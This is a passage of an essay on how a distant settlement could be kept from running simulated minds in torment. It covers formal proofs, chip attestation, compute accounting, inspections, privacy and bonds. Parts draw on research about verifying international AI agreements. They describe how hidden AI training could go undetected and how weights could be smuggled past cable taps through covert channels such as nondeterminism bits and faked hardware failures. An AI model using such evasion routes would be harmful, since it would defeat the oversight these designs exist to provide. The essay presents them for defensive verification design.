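Within a year, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, the company's AI, had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Some of the proofs show that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. Verifying the core of one small operating system had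 earlier taken 20 person-years.

These proofs concern compiled code, the form in which a processor runs a program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. Because the proof starts from the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. This suits a grantor because attestation also identifies compiled code, so the monitor can match the hash in a chip's report to the exact program that the proof covers.

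Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the grantor can refuse any program that comes without a proof. It could demand proof that the temple's heating software never loads an unlisted file or exceeds a set amount of computation. The 2026 results make such demands realistic for ordinary software, but nobody has proved anything comparable about how a large neural network feels.

### The specification gap

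A proof checker compares a program with a specification that somebody wrote. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions behind it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

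Since suffering has no mathematical definition, the specification has to use a stand-in, such as the absence of a global workspace or a limit on computation. Suppose the grantor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that pain can occur without a global workspace. Proofs as reliable as Sable's, which has an error rate of about 1 in 10^31, would not lower that probability. They might even do harm if officials took them as proof that there is no pain.

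The same gap affects agreements on AI. People fear what a model can do, but a rule may instead limit the number of operations used to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of rules as a separate unsolved problem and suggests conservative limits, with periodic review, where precise ones are impossible. This advice also applies to preventing the creation of suffering minds, except that a limit on computation strict enough to be safe might also prevent the community from having children.

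### The completeness problem

Even if the definition is right, every declared machine attests, and every proof checks out, the temple builders could run their hell on a computer in a cave. A proof about declared work gives no information about undeclared work, so it can't show that a community has no secret computer.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into four tasks, which fit this case closely:

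- confirming that the declared work took place as described
- confirming that this work obeyed the rules
- ruling out undeclared work on declared machines
- ruling out undeclared machines

Attestation and succinct proofs serve the first task, and formal verification serves the second. The last two tasks make up the completeness problem. A careful violator will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. If the verifier would detect a false report 99.9 percent of the time but a hidden computer only 20 percent of the time, the chance of catching that violator is 20 percent.

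To rule out undeclared work on known machines, the verifier can use *compute accounting*, which means calculating how much a machine could have done in a year, adding up the declared work and asking about any difference. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of them technical. Security features in the chips could log what each one does, taps on the cables between chips could record their traffic, and sensors could measure quantities such as power use. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress.

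The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A company training a forbidden AI model employs people who might object, but a community that crossed four light years together to build a hell may not contain anyone who would report it.

The six layers are also meant for large projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. The paper gives good reasons for this limit, since smaller projects are harder to distinguish from noise and checking them would intrude on far more people. But a hell could be small enough to fall below the limit. If simulating one mind takes 10^18 operations a second, as guessed earlier, one victim would need about a thousand of today's best AI chips. At Landauer's limit for a computer at room temperature, the same mind would need 3 milliwatts, less than an indicator light.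 If the temple builders' declared computers used 100 gigawatts and the accounts were accurate to within 1 percent, a gigawatt could go missing unnoticed, enough to run about 350 billion such minds at that efficiency.

### Tapping every cable

Cankaya and colleagues have a design for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Neither the owner nor the verifier would trust a chip the other had supplied, so the design has no processor that both must trust. A device on each outgoing cable hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the traffic itself. When the verifier challenges a hash, the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch the other's equipment but can't interfere with it.

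The owner might still hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused fields. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unused fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each random number and commit to their part before seeing the other's, so neither can use it to send a signal. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, but nobody has tested the complete system.

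Some leaks would remain. AI models don't always give exactly the same output when rerun, so a check has to allow small differences, and an owner could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 million bits a second this way, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry about a thousand more bits a day. Making the models' outputs exactly repeatable would close most of the larger leak.

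This design is a strong defence when the forbidden work is valuable only to someone outside. A secret AI model is useless to its makers if they can't get it or its answers out of the building. But a simulated hell doesn't need to send anything out. If its makers care only that the wicked suffer, it could run forever even if the taps worked perfectly. A community that wanted to watch the suffering, like Tertullian's saints, would at least need images sent out. The paper acknowledges that its taps stop results from leaving but don't directly prevent secret work. To address that, it suggests further taps inside the data centre.

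### Finding machines that nobody declared

Ansari's 2026 survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls work today, while meters inside chips, proofs of training and built-in off-switches still need research. Verifying a treaty depends most on the mechanisms that still need research. The survey cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. This delay is trivial for settlers who have yet to leave, though it is serious for a treaty between today's governments.

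*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as violations come to need less computing, the first part of an agreement to fail is the search for hidden machines. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI set out to catalogue the largest facilities, and those it found house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

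If the earlier guess about minds is right, a 10-megawatt data centre could run about ten victims with today's chips and more than three billion with computers operating at Landauer's limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they only have to search for hidden machines once, when the agreement begins. Even that one search is very hard on Earth. At Alpha Centauri it could be easy if the monitor arrives before the settlers, searches their ships and runs the only chip factory, because the settlers would then have no old machines to hide.

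The settlers could later build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for the most advanced chips, because the plants are so large and complex, but they expect it to become feasible as the computing needed for a violation falls. They leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. This exclusion makes sense for an agreement about the most capable AI, for which old chips may be too slow. But a mind that runs at a hundredth of normal speed can still be in agony, so the monitor would have to track every device that can compute. Over a million years, the settlers' descendants would also have time to make crude ones by hand.

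### One year at Alpha Centauri

Suppose the temple builders have accepted all of this. They have a million registered machines, run a billion programs a year, and send the grantor an annual proof of compliance.

| What happens | What the verifier learns | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor registers each machine as it leaves the factory | Every registered key belongs to a properly made chip | There is no second factory |
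| Every machine attests before it runs a program | Registered machines loaded only licensed programs and files | Nobody has extracted a key |
| The community commits to its records, then proves 3.2 million that the monitor picks at random | With 96 percent confidence, fewer than one record in a million is false | The mathematics behind the proofs is sound |
| Meters compare the declared work with the power used | The two agree to within 1 percent | The missing 1 percent is measurement error |
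| Each licensed program comes with a machine-checked proof | The program obeys the written rule | The rule describes suffering correctly |

The community has to commit to its records before the monitor chooses the sample. Otherwise it could falsify only the records it knew nobody would check. To keep the yearly message short, the community could also produce one more proof, showing that the monitor's software had accepted all the other proofs. Solberg has built part of such a system.

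When the message reaches Earth, the grantor can conclude that the registered machines very probably ran licensed programs that met the written definition. It can conclude that nobody at Alpha Centauri was suffering only if the five assumptions in the last column also hold. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 77 percent chance that all five were true. In practice, they are far from equally likely. The mathematics is the safest, while the definition of suffering and the absence of a second factory are the most doubtful, so spending more on stronger proofs would mostly fail to address the largest doubts.

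The message also comes too late to protect anyone, so it mainly gives the grantor evidence that the monitor is still working. If no message comes, the grantor has some reason to suspect a violation. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear agreements. At this distance, though, the transmitter could also have broken.

### Keys, chips and mathematics grow old

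A digital signature is secure only while forging it is too hard, and what counts as too hard changes over time. RSA, an encryption and signing method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. According to Scientific American, the inventors' company published a list of such products in 1991 as a challenge. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored one that is 862 bits long. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in a catalogue of unusual primes, dates the previous record to February 2020. That number had 829 bits, so the record grew by 33 bits in six and a half years.

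The keys in common use are much longer. According to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, breaking an 862-bit key is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit secret. A 2,048-bit key is usually rated at 112 bits, which makes it about 275 billion times harder to break. But if attackers' computing power doubled every two years, that margin would be gone in 76 years, before slow settlers reached Alpha Centauri, and a large quantum computer could end it sooner.

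Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead of factoring, and Xia and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as plausibly safe against quantum computers. But their designers had attackers on Earth in mind. Someone who can test forgeries in private would need around 2^103 (10^31) attempts to get a false Sable proof accepted. If each attempt took a million operations, the room-temperature Dyson sphere described earlier could make them all in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. If a forgery took 2^256 attempts instead, the same sphere would need more than 10^28 years. A grantor that hands out stars should set its security levels with such attackers in mind. Alternatively, the monitor could choose the random challenges itself during each proof, so that a forger could make only one attempt at a time and the monitor would see each one.

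Chips also age, so every chip at Alpha Centauri will need replacing many times. Ansari notes that hardware must be replaced, too, when a cryptographic method built into it fails. Each new generation of chips can receive its keys from the old one, but only while the old keys are still secure. After that, a forger could register machines that don't exist, or pass off a machine in a cave as an honest one. The grantor is too far away to supervise the change, so the monitor needs the authority to retire a failing method by itself. It should carry several unrelated methods from the start, so that one discovery can't break them all.

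A proof that the monitor checked in year 100 is still good evidence in year 300, even if someone has broken the method by then, because nobody could have forged it at the time. But anyone who copied the temple builders' encrypted records in year 100 could read them in year 300 if the encryption had been broken by then. The temple builders would be safer if they kept their own records and gave the monitor only hashes, as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, and safer still if they deleted the records after each year's checks. However, if researchers later found that a licensed program had been suffering all along, those records might be the only way to learn how many minds it had harmed.

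## Inspection rights and the privacy of simulations

The temple builders can prove that their registered machines ran licensed programs, but this doesn't show that life inside those programs is bearable. The same kind of mind can be content in one simulation and in agony in another, depending on what happens to it there, so somebody may have to look inside to rule out agony. But if the temple builders are digital, they also sleep, argue and pray in simulations, and an inspector with access to a simulation's data can read the memories of everyone living in it.

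Arms inspectors have long faced a milder form of this conflict, because governments want to check one another's weapons sites without revealing their own secrets.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by the agency's former head of safeguards Olli Heinonen, describes how this works. For each plant, a document lists where inspectors may routinely go and how often. The agency must protect industrial secrets. It must also check that a country's declaration is correct and complete. If inspectors find an inconsistency, the country first gets a chance to explain it. If the explanation fails, the agency can request a special inspection.

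Romania requested a special inspection itself in 1992, after discovering that its previous government had secretly experimented with reprocessing nuclear fuel. North Korea's declared plutonium didn't match its nuclear waste, according to an IAEA fact sheet, and it refused to let inspectors see two sites that seemed to store more waste. In February 1993 the agency invoked its special inspection procedure, and North Korea refused again. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council, but it can't physically stop a violation, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

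In North Korea, the accounts showed that something was missing, but nobody could force the country to allow an inspection. An embedded monitor that controls the power supply can enforce inspections more easily, because it can switch off any computer whose owner refuses one.

Heinonen also notes that the agency has reported breaches by eight countries, none of which had at the time accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. This may be because wider access deters cheating, or because countries that plan to cheat avoid the agreement. In either case, a grantor should require wider access.

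### Managed access and visits in space

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out a compromise called managed access. Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, or limit laboratory tests to checking whether banned chemicals are present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is not part of a violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

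A household in a simulation could have a similar right to hide its conversations, as long as it found another way to show that nobody there was suffering. But the convention's timetable would not work. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them in. Chemicals leave residues that are hard to remove in that time, but the makers of a simulated hell could delete it in seconds. If they kept it running, victims running a thousand times faster than human brains would experience 12 years of it in those 108 hours.

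The monitor should therefore freeze a simulation before telling anyone about a planned inspection. The inhabitants would not experience the pause, but they would find afterwards that time had passed outside.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has instead investigated suspected chemical attacks through improvised missions. Countries probably avoid requesting challenge inspections partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. A star system that loses nothing by ignoring a simulated hell in a neighbouring system would have even less reason to request an inspection.

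Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other member states "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable notice and avoid interfering with normal operations. Read literally, the article doesn't cover a computer that orbits a star on its own, since the computer isn't on a celestial body. Haqq-Misra adds that the article refers to visits, not remote monitoring, and that no state has yet tested it.

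An embedded monitor is already on site, so it avoids the interstellar journey that makes inspection visits doubtful, but the reciprocity of those visits is worth keeping. If the temple builders could station their own monitor among the grantor's simulations, they would have some assurance that the ban bound both sides, and the grantor would have a reason not to demand powers it would hate to see used on itself.

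### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors who supervise the dismantling of nuclear warheads need to know that each one is real, but its owner can't let them learn the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), illustrate their solution with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

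1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, with a different number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles, which makes him fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags, but he can't work out how many marbles were in them because he doesn't know how many Alice started with.

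In the real test, one bag stands for a warhead known to be genuine and the other for the warhead under test, and the marbles stand for counts of neutrons that pass through them. In a later design, described in slides by Glaser (2015), the owner loads two sets of detectors in advance and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object. A cheating owner has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but the inspector's confidence reaches 95 percent after five rounds. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues have since shown that they can compare objects without revealing sensitive information, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

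*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggests that the technique could also compare personal data without measuring it. Applying it to simulations is difficult because inspectors would need something to compare them with. Two warheads of the same type should be nearly identical, but two simulated people who start from the same licensed program will soon have different memories, and there is no reference copy of an acceptable life.

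The alternative is to test for an agreed property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium or a maximum level of pain. Glaser and colleagues point out that once both sides have fixed the threshold, the host knows which violations will escape detection. A community could keep its victims' pain just below the agreed maximum.

### Open access, suspicion and sampling

Under open access, the monitor reads every simulation all the time. It would catch any suffering it could recognise, but nobody in the community would have a private thought, and anyone who took control of the monitor would have a complete record of everyone's beliefs. If a community prizes solitude or silent prayer, its residual share, r, might fall a long way even though it never wanted to hurt anyone.

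The monitor could instead open a simulation only when it had grounds for suspicion. This would leave most people alone, and it works reasonably well for crimes on Earth, where victims have neighbours and relatives who may notice that something is wrong. But a sealed simulation can contain extreme suffering without any outward sign, so this rule would miss the violations that were hidden best.

Inspectors can check simulations at random without suspecting or accusing anyone. Suppose 1 percent of a community's simulations break the rule. By the formula used earlier for sampled proofs, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This holds whether the community runs a hundred thousand simulations or a trillion. Finding rarer violations takes many more checks.

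| Simulations in breach | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |
| A single one among a million | 0.03% | 950,000 |

Repeating the checks makes a breach more likely to be caught. If the monitor makes 300 new checks every month, a community with 1 simulation in 10,000 in breach has a 30 percent chance of being caught within a year and a 97 percent chance within ten. But a single hell among a million simulations would have an even chance of going undetected for about 190 years, and an innocent household in that community would have a one in four chance of being inspected within 80 years.

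The monitor can improve its odds of finding a hell by choosing simulations in proportion to the computing they use. Each check would then have a 1 percent chance of finding a hell that used 1 percent of the community's computing, and 300 checks would probably find it. The monitor would still miss small hells. All these figures assume that the monitor can recognise suffering and that its list includes every simulation.

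### A sealed inspector

The inspector could also be an AI in a sealed machine that reads the whole simulation, reports only "violation" or "none", and then erases everything it has seen. Warhead inspectors have a version of this called an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows a green or red light. Glaser and colleagues explain that the host must be sure the device leaks nothing (certification), while the inspectors must be sure it works as designed and that the host hasn't tampered with it (authentication). They designed their own method to avoid these barriers, because the added complexity makes both tasks harder.

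An AI able to judge whether a mind is suffering would be far more complex than a neutron counter. Certifying it might still be manageable, since a machine-checked proof could show that the inspector's software sends out only a single yes or no. But no proof could show that the AI's judgment is right as long as suffering lacks a mathematical definition.

The question also has to stay fixed. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one person from a million, so a grantor free to keep changing the question could find out who had lost their faith or was planning to vote against the grantor.

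If an inspector reports only "violation", the accused community has nothing specific to answer. Even a good test may raise far more false alarms than true ones when applied to a billion programs, so the first alarm should only pause the simulation. A second sealed inspector, built on a different theory of consciousness, could then examine the simulation. If the second inspector also found a violation, the community would have to open part of the simulation to inspection, as under managed access. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Without the pause, victims could go on suffering while those parties deliberated.

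### Reading and copying minds

Reading a digital mind can expose what its owner believes, including things she has never admitted to herself, whereas a house search exposes what she owns and perhaps what she has written down. She may feel violated even if the reader is a machine that immediately deletes what it reads. Access to people's beliefs would also make it harder for a grantor to keep a promise to leave those beliefs alone. Idaho needed an oath to identify people who believed in plural marriage, but a grantor that could read minds could identify them without asking.

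An inspector could study a copy of a simulation to avoid disturbing the original, but the copy's inhabitants may be people too. In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether a computer that runs a simulated brain three times, to guard against errors, creates three consciousnesses. If it does, running a copy of a simulated hell is no better than rerunning the original. Even if the simulation is pleasant, its copied inhabitants might object to the inspector ending their lives when the inspection is over. The inspector could avoid this by reading a frozen simulation without running it or, if she had to see it in motion, by watching the original.

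Aaronson also explores, without endorsing, the view that a system is conscious only if it has irreversible physical effects. On this view, a perfectly reversible computation would not be conscious, and any torture in it could be undone, or "untortured". The temple builders might find this an attractive defence. They would also have a practical reason to use a reversible computer, because running the hell backwards would erase the evidence. The monitor would therefore have to check such computers while they were running.

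### Encrypted minds

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result, but to anyone else the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with a thought experiment in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. The question is whether the computer would still be producing your consciousness.

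The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably would, assuming that an ordinary digital mind can be conscious.

- With the key beside the computer, encryption is only one more layer of software, and the decrypted results are the same as those of a conscious mind. A company might encrypt its simulated workers and decrypt only their finished work, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody had experienced doing it.
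- Moving the key a centimetre away can't switch off an experience, and neither can moving it another centimetre, all the way out to a light year.
- Destroying a key that is already a light year away can't switch it off either, unless consciousness depends on distant events that make no difference to the computer.

If jessicata is right, a mind can suffer in a computer, and an inspector could examine every atom of that computer without learning anything about the mind's experience in any feasible amount of time. A critic could deny the first step and hold that encryption removes consciousness even when the key is nearby. Aaronson explores a view under which the encrypted brain might not be conscious, because consciousness would require physical events that are not themselves encrypted. But the sample clause protects any system with at least a 1 percent chance of being conscious, and few people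 could be 99 percent sure that jessicata is wrong.

A list of approved programs can't keep out a simulated hell if one of those programs runs other programs in encrypted form, since the hell could be loaded as encrypted data. The monitor could hold a copy of every key, but then people would have to trust it not to look at their private simulations.

Encryption also offers a better solution, which would let the monitor inspect every mind in the simulation without anyone reading their thoughts. The monitor could run its sealed inspector on the encrypted simulation, which would produce an encrypted answer. The community would decrypt only that answer and give a zero-knowledge proof that it had done so honestly.

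An encrypted simulation can be inspected only while somebody has the key and is willing to use it. If the community refuses to use it, the monitor can pause the simulation. If the key no longer exists, nobody will ever know whether the people inside are suffering or happy, and shutting the computer down might kill a billion happy people. The monitor should therefore check that a working key exists before an encrypted simulation starts, and keep checking while it runs.

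### A way to complain or leave

A monitor would have less need to look inside a simulation if the inhabitants could report when something was wrong. It could give every mind a private line that the mind's makers can't tap or cut, and keep spare computers ready for anyone who wants to leave. The monitor would have to move these minds rather than copy them, because copying a victim would leave the original suffering in the simulation.

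A channel for victims to report abuse is more promising than relying on whistleblowers, because victims usually have no loyalty to their tormentors. The channel should also be open to the community's members, and the grantor could promise lenient treatment to people who report their predecessors' conduct, as Romania's new government did in 1992.

A lack of complaints can also be informative. Suppose that in ordinary simulations one inhabitant in a thousand complains about something each year, however minor. A simulation with a million inhabitants should then produce about a thousand complaints a year. If it produces none, either the complaint line is broken or somebody has designed the inhabitants not to use it.

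A complaint channel fails if minds are built to misreport their own welfare. A careful designer would expect inspectors to notice unusually few complaints, and would build minds that grumble about the weather at the normal rate but never mention their pain. The channel also fails for simulated animals and infants, which can't use it. Some victims might believe that they deserve their punishment and consider it a sin to ask for help. If the simulation's output is encrypted and only its makers hold the key, inspectors can't tell a request for help from random data. A complaint can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but inspectors can't take an absence of complaints as proof that all is well.

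### Whose privacy

The case for a strong right to privacy starts with the innocent, who will be nearly everyone the monitor inspects. They will have nowhere private to go, because the monitor inspects their homes. People who know that someone may read their thoughts will probably start to censor them, and a community that does so for a million years could lose its ability to dissent. Its members may also reasonably doubt that the monitor will serve decent people for that long. A strong right would forbid anyone to read a mind without its owner's consent, even to look for victims.

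The opposing case is that privacy covers a person's own life but not other people she keeps hidden. A man with a prisoner in his cellar can't refuse a search by saying the cellar is private, because the prisoner has a claim too, and she wants someone to find her. Likewise, the memory of a sinner in a simulated hell belongs to the sinner, not to the community that owns the computer.

This argument is convincing about the guilty, but the monitor can't identify them without looking, so most of the intrusion falls on the innocent. That is a reason to make searches as narrow as possible, and much of the checking doesn't require reading anyone's mind. Suppose, as before, that simulating one mind takes 10^18 operations a second. A household of five with an allowance of 6 × 10^18 has 10^18 left after running its residents, which must cover their surroundings and could support at most one hidden victim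 at human speed. The monitor could limit itself to metering such a home, keeping the complaint line open and making an occasional sealed check. It would watch more closely where there was a lot of spare computing, where the minds were of a new kind, or where nobody ever complained.

The two claims conflict most directly over mind crime, the abuse of minds inside another mind's thoughts. As far as anyone knows, a human-sized mind can't commit it, but a planet-sized mind might have a billion victims, and no one could find them without reading its thoughts. The grantor could guarantee privacy to minds below a certain size, and let any mind that wanted to grow beyond it choose between privacy and the extra capacity.

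## Bonds, staged grants and the risk of extortion

By the time an inspector finds a simulated hell, minds have already suffered in it. A bond is meant to give the temple builders a reason never to start one, since they lose the bond if the inspector finds a breach.

### How large a bond must be

Let g be what a community would gain from a violation, by its own standards, and let B be what it would lose with the bond. Someone detects the violation with probability p, and the community loses the bond t years after the violation. Most people care less about a loss the further off it is. If the community discounts the future at a rate k, losing B in t years matters as much to it as losing B·e^(−kt) today. The violation isn't worth the risk if p·B·e^(−kt) ≥ g, which means

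B ≥ g·e^(kt)/p.

For a community 100 light years away, t is about 200 years, because evidence and orders travel no faster than light. If p is 0.5 and k is 1 percent a year, the bond has to be worth about 15 times the gain (e^2/0.5 = 14.8). It would need to be only twice the gain for a community that cared equally about all times (k = 0), but about 800 times the gain for one with k at 3 percent. If a custodian lives nearby and can seize the bond without asking Earth, t is close to zero, and a bond of about twice the gain is enough for all three values of k.

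The gain may also grow with the delay. If a hell is worth 1 unit a year to its makers and runs for 200 years before anyone acts, then g is 200 for a community with k = 0, and the bond has to be worth 400.

No community can lose more than it has, which limits what a bond can do. The table uses the values invented earlier for four communities and assumes that each would get the full benefit of its violation before losing its entire share.

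| Community | Most it can lose | Gain from violating | Ratio | When the threat of losing everything deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple builders | 95 | 5 | 19 | Even with p = 0.5, t = 200 and k = 1% |
| Seeders | 54 | 36 | 1.5 | Only with no delay and p of at least two-thirds |
| Tribunal | 10 | 90 | 0.11 | Never |
| Witnesses | −10 | 60 | Below zero | Never |

Since p is at most 1 and e^(kt) is at least 1, the bond must be at least as large as the gain. A community with a residual share below one half therefore has too little to lose, however good the detection. The Tribunal would give up its courts and prisons to make the tyrants suffer in full, and the Witnesses would be glad to lose a share they dislike. A bond also can't deter a sect whose star is worthless to it without a hell, or anyone who gives the forbidden act infinite weight. Against these communities, the grantor has to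 rely on a monitor that can refuse to run the program.

### Large penalties and rare checks

Because only the product of p and B matters, a grantor could save money by checking very rarely and demanding an enormous bond. Employers could do the same to deter dishonest staff, but they spend heavily on monitoring instead. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) find the most plausible explanations to be that the law limits penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments hurt morale.

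False alarms are another reason against huge bonds, because a larger bond makes each mistake worse. An honest community with a 1 percent risk each century of wrongly losing its bond should expect to lose it 100 times in a million years. Better detection can make these mistakes rarer.

The custodian may be dishonest too, since a rich community that wants its bond back will have centuries in which to bribe it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to stop enforcers from taking bribes. One of their solutions is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal costs them more than a bribe is worth. In a simple version with no delay, an enforcer who could take a bribe b in the last year of a career needs a premium of at least b/p that year, the same inequality as for the bond. Smaller premiums are enough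 in earlier years, because an enforcer caught early also loses all the later ones. The government can recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee, according to *Law Enforcement Malfeasance And The Compensation Of Enforcers* (2016), a set of study notes on the paper. The fee then works as a bond that an honest enforcer earns back over a career.

### Assurance bonds

A bond can also cover uncertain harm. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, considers unprecedented activities, whose inventors have little private incentive to find out whether these activities will cause a disaster like thalidomide. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, propose that a firm deposit the cost of the largest damage its project might do. The money would earn interest in escrow,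 and the firm would get it back by showing that the damage had not occurred. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the firm and gives the firm a reason to pay for research.

A community that wants to create a new kind of mind could post a bond like this while researchers study whether the mind suffers. The bond is much less suitable for guarding against a hidden hell, because of the completeness problem. If a grantor insisted on proof that the temple builders had no secret computer, it would never return their deposit, even if they were honest.

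### What happened to the mine bonds

Since 1977, U.S. law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and guarantee the cost in advance. They can pay a surety company to provide the guarantee, deposit collateral such as cash, or "self-bond", which means promising to pay out of their own funds. Regulators held guarantees worth about $10.2 billion in 2017, of which about 12 percent were self-bonds, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

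Between July 2007 and June 2016, mine operators forfeited more than 450 of these guarantees. The money covered the required work in 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the rest, regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough. The figures include only cases where the incentive had already failed and leave out every company that restored its land to get its bond back, so they are evidence about whether bonds pay for repairs, not about how well they deter.

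Some bonds were too small from the beginning. Pegasus Gold, which had operated six metal mines in Montana, went bankrupt in 1998. Two years later, according to Mitchell (2004) in *Metal Mine Bonding in Montana*, a legislative committee found that the state's metal mine bonds were at least $24.6 million below the regulator's own estimates of cleanup costs. The state also learned to add as much as 30 to 40 percent to its calculations, because a government that takes over a cleanup has to pay for management and equipment that the company already had. Sureties declined every opportunity to restore a mine themselves.

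Other bonds left out the worst damage because nobody had expected it. At Pegasus's Landusky mine, digging had lowered the water table and exposed minerals that turned a nearby stream acidic. According to the Montana Department of Natural Resources and Conservation's *Final Environmental Assessment*, no bond covered this damage because it became evident only after the company went bankrupt. The department expects the treatment plant to run for several more decades. The Center for Public Integrity's *Companies polluted western waters taxpayers are picking up the tab* puts the state's spending on water pollution at Landusky and the neighbouring Zortman mine at up to $2 million a year. After the bankruptcy, Montana's legislators rejected proposals to add 10 percent to every bond for unforeseen costs and to hold that extra money for ten years after the cleanup.

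A grantor that bases the size of the temple builders' bond on the hell everyone has been discussing could make the same mistake, because the greatest harm might come from an approved kind of mind that turns out to suffer. A reserve for unforeseen harm would help, but it could only pay for the survivors' care. Unlike a polluted stream, a century of torment can't be put right with money, so a bond against suffering has to work almost entirely by deterrence.

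Self-bonds had a more basic weakness. Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. Joe Pizarchik, then head of the federal mining regulator, said there was "no money behind that promise" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program*, 2016). By late 2017 the companies had replaced their self-bonds or expected to. But self-bonding was still legal as of February 2026, although GAO had asked Congress to consider ending it.

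A community that pledges its own star has posted a self-bond. If it rebels, it owes the star to the grantor, but the rebellion also stops the grantor from collecting it. The bond therefore has to consist of things the community doesn't control. A neighbour could act as surety, but sureties can fail too. One in Alabama had guaranteed $760,000, of which the state had collected only $127,000 when the surety became insolvent.

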